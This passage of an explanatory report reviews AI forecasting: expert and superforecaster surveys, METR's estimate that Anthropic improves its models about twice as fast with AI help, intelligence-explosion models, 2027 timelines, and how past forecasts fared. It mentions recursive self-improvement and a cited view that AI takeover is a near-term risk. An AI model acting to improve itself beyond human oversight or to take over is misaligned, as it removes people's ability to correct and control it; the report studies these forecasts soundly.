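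Panellists also forecast some events without assuming either path. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters see a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. For experts, that implies a roughly 16% unconditional chance of such an event by 2031, with the same caution about multiplying medians.

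The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension does not count toward this forecast, which covers only initial releases, because Anthropic had already released both models.

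People who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its earlier Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought that such restraint by companies makes official action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether its maker may release it. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be commercially available, so a restriction could delay AGI under that definition even if a company had already built it.

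### The case for fast progress and the case for slow

Panellists who expect fast progress rely mainly on the recent record. One was very impressed by progress since ChatGPT appeared. Another argument is that AI will speed up its own development, so past rates of progress underestimate future ones. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the panel's fourth wave to explore this argument because some experts believe such a speed-up could lead to an explosion of capabilities.

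The doubters' reasons are more varied. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes an expert who thought that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years. The expert wrote that even unexpectedly fast advances in AI would run into unforeseen barriers, because "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it." Another panellist expected bottlenecks. In the tenth wave, many forecasters doubted that drugs found by AI would soon do much to reduce deaths from diseases such as malaria, because those deaths result largely from poverty and inadequate health systems.

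Most of these are arguments about adoption. A malaria drug can exist for years without reaching the people who need it, and a hospital can be slow to reorganise around a system that already outperforms its staff. Someone could accept all of this and still expect AGI, as LEAP defines it, by 2030, because the definition doesn't depend on how many people use the system. These arguments support low forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 much better than they support late forecasts of when AI will reach particular capabilities.

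The remark about jobs looking easy, by contrast, gives a reason to doubt the capability itself. People who list an occupation's tasks tend to leave out the parts they have never had to do, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. A benchmark built from such a list will overstate how close AI is to doing the job. Hong's results fit this explanation, as does Mythos 5's tendency to choose poor measures of success in METR's test.

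Whether the weakness lasts depends largely on how developers train the models. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America, relaying a report from *MIT Technology Review*, explains that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. The disagreement over dates for AGI is largely about whether skill gained on checkable problems carries over to problems that are hard to check.

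The evidence so far partly supports both sides. As optimists would predict, models trained heavily on checkable problems have become useful for much more than those problems. But models that can finish a week of well-specified software work have not yet designed an evaluation that METR's staff find useful. If they start designing useful ones, the doubters will lose their best argument about capability. If their evaluations are still not useful after the time horizon has doubled several more times, dates around 2050 will look much more reasonable than they would based on METR's trend line alone.

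## Will AI speed up its own development before 2028?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the difference. The consequences are much less clear. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary during 2027. Critics reply that extra computing power explains much of the speed-up, and that being good at AI research doesn't make a system good at everything else.

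### The feedback loop

In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described how AI could speed up its own development. AI would do some of the work of improving AI, the improved AI would do that work better, and the cycle would repeat. If each round took less time than the last, Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. Forecasters multiply computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". A model trained with twice the computing power and algorithms that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. AI can help find better algorithms within weeks, whereas data centres take years to build, so AI would speed up its own development mainly by improving algorithms.

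Two things hold it back. Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes scarce chips, and good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, and suppose AI does all the research, so that research labour grows in proportion to A. In a simple model,

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Here λ reflects how much extra labour helps when the computing power for experiments is fixed, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before, so a six-month doubling is followed by one of 5.2 months, and this acceleration leads to an explosion. If β is instead 0.7, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so there is no explosion even though AI is still improving AI.

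Human judgement can also limit the gain. As long as people decide which experiments are worth running, better algorithms don't add labour to that step, so it becomes the bottleneck.

### Faster workers and faster progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026, but calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Even writing code eight times as fast would not make the company's models improve eight times as fast. Other company figures are similarly narrow. According to Tom's Hardware, an internal test measures how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

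Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter measure. AI provides a fourfold speed-up if Anthropic would be equally happy to give it up in exchange for all its technical staff doing four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic suggested a figure of four in the spring, but the author thought it very unlikely that the company's models were that useful at the time.

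Overall progress is harder still to speed up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the speed-up in labour it would take. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. When algorithms normally account for a share s of progress, they must improve faster by a factor of

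1 + 1/s

That is 3 if s is 1/2 and 2.5 if s is 2/3, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She lowers the bottom of the range to 2 because nobody knows exactly how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so labour must be multiplied by the square of that factor, which is four to nine. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates a multiple of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, though people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

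### What forecasters and researchers expected in 2025

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to grow much faster, and expected any acceleration to come mostly from improvements made after a model's initial training.

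The forecasters then estimated the probability of a tripling if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, and the specialists' barely changed, to 20.5%. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement. It's odd that the specialists' median changed so little, since automated research is the main reason to expect a tripling. But with only eight specialists, the median can stay the same while individual answers change a great deal, so the pilot is weak evidence of how they reason.

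Neither the specialists nor the superforecasters would have learned much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. If a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists would have considered a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still have doubted it. The institute later asked its much larger LEAP panel about automated research in the survey's fourth wave.

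Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and spoke to 25 of them, asking for reasons instead of probabilities. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes discoveries. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

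The 25 researchers disagreed about the obstacles to AI speeding up its own development. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often thought that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs first. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI would easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

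Both camps have reasons to be biased. Company researchers have seen several generations of models disprove objections that once sounded convincing, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics gain respect by being critical, and one interviewee said that raising the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The sample also wasn't random, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through recommendations and professional contacts. Developments since the interviews have supported the company researchers' view on programming, but the disagreement about ideas is still unresolved.

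### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is the best evidence so far on whether AI has started to speed up its own development. A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

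The central measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The annual rise in the score went from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR puts the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes one method of analysis, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

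Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look like a bigger jump than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The public data don't show which explanation is correct, so 1.4 is a serious alternative to the headline figure.

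Outsiders cannot reproduce the acceleration from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The steeper trend appears once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of the Mythos jump, suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusual amount of training compute for that model, which would make the jump temporary. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but its evidence for this is among the material that Anthropic removed.

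The claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is less certain than the estimate of the pace. METR calls the 80% figure a guess, and it applies to the acceleration in October 2026, not to the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So the speed-up so far comes from people working with AI.

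Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

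Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. But METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz says they had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

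Anthropic's own statements are close to METR's estimate. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling that is plausibly due to AI as a threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

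### From a doubled pace to 2027

The AI Futures Project had been moving its forecasts earlier all year. Until August it mainly forecast the arrival of the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

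The forecast depended heavily on the time horizon that an automated coder requires, which nobody could measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this uncertainty a "huge weakness" of the method, and they turned to the speed-up that engineers get from AI. They subtract one from the speed-up, because a speed-up of one means no help, and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes engineers three times as fast today and the remainder doubles every six months, they will be 33 times as fast in two years. The group's dates changed little in August.

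METR's report then changed these forecasts a great deal. The new target was the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much of the recent speedup was due to AI. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which matches their figure.

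They compared this with their existing model, which simulates many futures, varying the uncertain quantities. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding. In those, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The median is later if the futures must also match an estimated factor of 1.2 in May.

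They also tried simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only futures that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
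| Speed-up reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

All of them now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They estimate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found general progress running behind it.

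Other people also changed their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Because these forecasters were largely reacting to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar view earlier, and Futu quoted him in May as giving a 60% chance that AI will be improving itself recursively by the end of 2028.

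### What carries the result

The February date relies on a model that had given less than a 4% chance to what METR appears to have found. The model may be right and the world unusual, or the model may be wrong. Suppose a reader was 70% confident in the model and thinks a finding like this had a 20% chance under any other explanation, including an error by METR. The model's share of the evidence is 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028 and the alternatives' share is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so her confidence in the model should fall to about 32%. Keeping only the futures that fit METR's finding skips this step. Lifland and colleagues discuss why their model went wrong, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

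The straight-line methods are more robust because they need only the recent pace to continue, not the feedback loop to strengthen, and they still give dates in 2027. But they assume that the threshold for a superhuman AI researcher is set correctly, and since no such researcher has existed, nobody knows how good at choosing experiments it would have to be. The methods also share much of their data. Several rely on Anthropic's account of its own automation or its staff's reports of their own productivity, so if Anthropic is too optimistic about these, the dates from all of those methods will be too early.

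Karthik Tadepalli attacks the 80% figure. He had largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then changed his mind. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but experiments use computing power as well. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which

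software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Tripling the pace of software progress requires 7.4 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, or 4.2 times as much if experiment compute doubles. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, each has to triple.

On this basis, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. By a rough calculation, if labour and compute rose together, labour would account for 55% of the gain, and AI's share could be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. That would reduce Lifland and colleagues' factor of 1.7 to about 1.4.

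This partly depends on what counts as a cause, since Anthropic might have bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because a company can run more copies of a model only if it has the chips, and it can't keep increasing experiment compute faster than its total supply without taking chips from customers or from training. Tadepalli's objection is a good reason to doubt that the pace will keep rising, though it doesn't undermine METR's estimate of the current pace.

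### Testing AI as a researcher

AI looked less impressive in METR's own tests on research tasks. METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed, and Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success in an open-ended project.

These results are compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic. The tests measure what AI can do unaided, whereas Anthropic's models can speed up research just by writing code and running experiments for people who know what to try. The tests are much more relevant to the forecast for 2027, which requires AI to work without those people.

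AI is doing much better at coding. Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, according to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

But even perfect coding would probably not be enough for a tenfold speed-up in labour. If AI instantly did a share f of a researcher's work and didn't help with the rest, she would work faster by a factor of

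1 / (1 − f)

If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, AI can't more than double her speed. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least 90% of her work, including most of the planning and interpretation of experiments. This calculation leaves out some gains, since cheap labour makes it worthwhile to run experiments that would otherwise have been skipped. Still, METR found that AI can't yet contribute very much on its own to the most important parts of model training, which is a reason to doubt the 12-fold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff.

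### From AI research to everything else

The forecast that AI will match top experts at almost everything also assumes that a superhuman AI researcher would soon learn other kinds of work. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report has no bearing on this assumption, because METR studied only AI research. People who expect slower progress often think that AI will be short of data on work outside AI research, and faster algorithms alone don't show what makes a negotiation succeed or how a patient will respond to a treatment.

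Lifland and colleagues could answer that a superhuman researcher would also find ways to learn from much less data, as people do. That is possible, but no one has shown it, and their forecast of 35% to 65% depends on it. The LEAP experts' median answers from the spring imply only about a 3% chance of AGI by 2028, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet. METR's report came out after the experts answered and would justify raising that figure, but not most of the way to 35%, because the experts' doubts were largely about work that METR's index doesn't measure.

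## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most forecasts of AI capability since 2022 have turned out too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Several company leaders overestimated progress.

The evidence comes mainly from three groups of forecasters. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results. The third group is the LEAP panel, whose members include the writer Benjamin Todd. The table also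 includes the researchers who answered ESPAI in 2024 and the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Who | When asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT experts | 2022 | 8.6% chance of AI reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | FrontierMath: 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
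| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | RE-Bench: 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | SWE-Bench Verified: 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | OSWorld: 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | Cybench: 62% | 82% |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | Major open mathematics problem solved in about 2054 | Solved in September 2026 |
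| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Todd, for LEAP | August 2025 | FrontierMath: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard): 14% in 2026 | At least 33% within weeks |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | 80% time horizon: 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

### Benchmark scores

The AI Digest respondents have the best record in the table. They were far more bullish than most AI researchers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, where a human expert in machine learning scores 1. Their forecasts were slightly too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and too low on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks.

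The respondents' big miss was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where their median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents wrote and suggests two reasons. Some respondents observed that the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these would draw attention to what the models could do in a cyberattack.

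The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was accurate partly because some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while the survey was open. o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025, so forecasts made a few weeks apart differed greatly in accuracy.

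LEAP's panellists did worse on similar questions. Todd expected more progress on FrontierMath than most of them did, and AI still passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute itself pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the experts expected about two. A gap of three problems would be weak evidence, but Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which is too far above the forecast to be explained by a few lucky answers.

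### The mathematics proofs of 2026

The largest error in the table is in mathematics. AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, four years later than in the previous year's survey. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

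Forecasters who answered later also gave low odds. In 2025, LEAP's median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, though Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. As late as summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that it would happen that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question remains open because it has stricter criteria, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

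Todd says he was wrong because he didn't expect AI to get through FrontierMath so quickly, and because he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many other forecasters probably thought the same about the gap, since it is wide for most people who are good at exams.

However, all these groups missed the same event, so it should count as one surprise, not five. Stronger evidence of a general bias is that forecasters also underestimated other results in other years. AI did better than most XPT participants expected on school-competition mathematics (the MATH benchmark), exam questions across many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY) and the Mathematical Olympiad. Experts gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

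### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He ranks superforecasters and the public last because they underestimated progress the most, and puts experts above them. He thinks only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and just slightly. As a rule of thumb, he expects what these leaders predict for six months from now to happen in six to 18 months.

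He reviews five of his own formal forecasts and reports that three were inside the range he had given and two were far too low. By his count, about three numbers in an article from March 2025 were on track and three or four were too slow.

The direction of these errors is clear, but their size is harder to judge because the questions are not a fair sample of what AI might do. Most are about benchmarks, which tend to use problems that a computer can mark, and AI companies train their models heavily on such problems. In August, Cotra scored ten predictions that she had made in January, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but roughly on track in messier work, such as making videos and organising events. No AI had come close to arranging a wedding for 100 guests. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy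 to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines creates another bias. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proven too low as early as March, but it can't be proven too high until the year ends. Anyone who checks in October will therefore find some of the underestimates and none of the overestimates. This affects LEAP's forecasts for 2026 and Todd's, but not the AI Digest survey, whose deadline had passed and which also has the most balanced errors.

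Five forecasts are also very few, and they all depend partly on how fast AI improved in the same 18 months.

### Predictions by company leaders

Todd's verdict on company leaders is generous. If something takes 18 months instead of six, the forecast was wrong by a factor of three. An error of that size hardly matters in a six-month forecast but matters a great deal in longer ones. When OpenAI announced its March 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher, the date was 29 months away. If the work took three times as long, it would finish in January 2033. This only illustrates how much the factor matters, since Todd proposed his rule for much shorter forecasts.

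Some of the best-known predictions of AI progress have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September and counted one as a hit, the Olympiad gold medal that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted in a bet. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. However, the site picks "the loudest public predictions", so it will tend to include the most extreme ones.

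The fourth miss shows why capability and economic effect need separate scores. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and said hospitals should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as wrong because the number of radiologists in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't settle how well AI reads scans, since demand for radiologists could grow even if software read many scans better than they do.

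Altman's prediction about agents was also partly about adoption. *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going*, in Tom's Guide, reports that he later admitted he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs. Company leaders seem to predict what AI can do better than how fast employers will use it, although Musk's prediction was about capability and still hasn't come true a year after its deadline.

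Other statements are too vague to score. Altman wrote that systems that start to point to AGI "are coming into view", and Amodei wrote that AGI "could come as early as 2026" (both quoted in Fortune, 2025). Neither statement can be proven wrong, because Altman gave no date and Amodei said only that AGI "could" come. Fortune adds that many researchers consider such claims marketing, and that the claims help to justify enormous investments.

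### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many dated numerical predictions, which is unusual for a scenario. In February 2026, its authors Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. They estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast, so a change that takes 12 months in the scenario took about 18 in reality. They later raised the estimate to 75% as more data arrived, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

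The result depends on the averaging method. The February figure of 65% weights each category of prediction equally. Weighting each individual prediction equally gives 75%, and the median across predictions is 84%. The authors prefer the 65% figure, which is less flattering to them, and they publish every prediction and its outcome so that others can regrade them.

Progress was slowest relative to the scenario on SWE-Bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace projected by the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, because the published graph contained an error. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including its account of personal-assistant agents struggling to find users while coding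 agents began to change programmers' work.

Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. It described the path its authors thought most likely, but their median forecasts were for later dates. A pace somewhat below 100% of the scenario's is therefore about what they should have expected.

By November the same group had instead underestimated progress. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their August model gave a very low probability to the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Within a year, the scenario had proved a little too fast and the model much too slow, so people who follow AI progress full time still can't predict it closely from one year to the next.

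### Reading an S-shaped curve as a straight line

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. The first concerns the shape of benchmark scores. A score usually rises slowly while the questions are too hard, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the maximum. The log-odds of a score p straighten this curve:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a model's ability improves steadily, the log-odds of its score tend to rise by equal steps. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and far more than a rise from 10% to 12% (0.20). A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two-point gain will therefore be far too pessimistic.

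The error grows with time. Suppose a score starts at 2% and its log-odds rise by 1 every six months. The last column extends a straight line through the first two scores.

| Time | Steady rise in log-odds | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 6 months | 5% | 5% |
| 1 year | 13% | 9% |
| 2 years | 53% | 15% |
| 3 years | 89% | 22% |

Near the top of the curve the error reverses, because a straight line keeps climbing after the real score has begun to level off.

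Log-odds also change how some of the misses compare. The AI Digest median was seven points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and almost 13 points too low on OSWorld. In log-odds the two errors are about equal, at 0.55 and 0.57, because a point is harder to gain at 80% than at 60%. The miss on Cybench is nearly twice as large, at 1.03. The conversion assumes that a perfect score is possible, but Epoch AI mentions that 5% to 10% of SWE-Bench Verified questions may be faulty, so the benchmark's real maximum is probably lower.

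The S-shape only partly explains what happened on FrontierMath. At the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. A forecaster who measured progress from o3's 24% a year earlier and extended it for nine months would have predicted 53% with a straight line and 55% with log-odds. The actual score was 94%. Measuring from the 2% before o3 would have given 70% with a straight line and 91% with log-odds. Log-odds helped much only when the trend included the jump from o3, and it wasn't obvious at the time that such jumps would continue.

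### Averaging an old trend with a new one

Todd's other explanation is that progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one.

At the old pace of seven months per doubling, for example, a one-hour METR time horizon would grow to about 11 hours in two years. At four months per doubling, it would reach 64 hours. A forecaster who averages the number of doublings would predict 26 hours, which is off by a factor of 2.4 whether the fast trend holds or the slow one returns.

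Hedging this way was sensible in early 2025 because it avoided the risk of a very large error, though it made a moderate one almost certain. Continuing to hedge as evidence for one trend accumulates is a mistake. Kokotajlo and colleagues used a doubling time of 5.5 months, halfway between 4 and 7, until early 2026. They then lowered it to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because several new models had fitted the faster trend.

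LEAP's panellists were slower to adjust. In spring 2026, when the fast trend was two years old, their median forecast for the end of the year still implied a doubling time of seven months. Even extrapolating the faster trend would have underestimated some results, because progress on FrontierMath sped up again in 2026. Forecasters who have recently adopted the faster trend could overestimate future results if progress slows.

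### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where dramatic change is rare and cautious forecasts are usually more accurate. Across all 38 resolved XPT questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. On the four AI questions, however, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than the experts did to the outcomes that occurred.

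If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would have been about 65 times better at predicting all of them together. But they aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four. Treating them as a single surprise reduces the experts' advantage to only about three to one. That is some reason, though not a strong one, to prefer experts' AI forecasts.

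The experts' better record on AI in this tournament may come from a general optimism about technology that happened to suit a field where progress was fast. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did.

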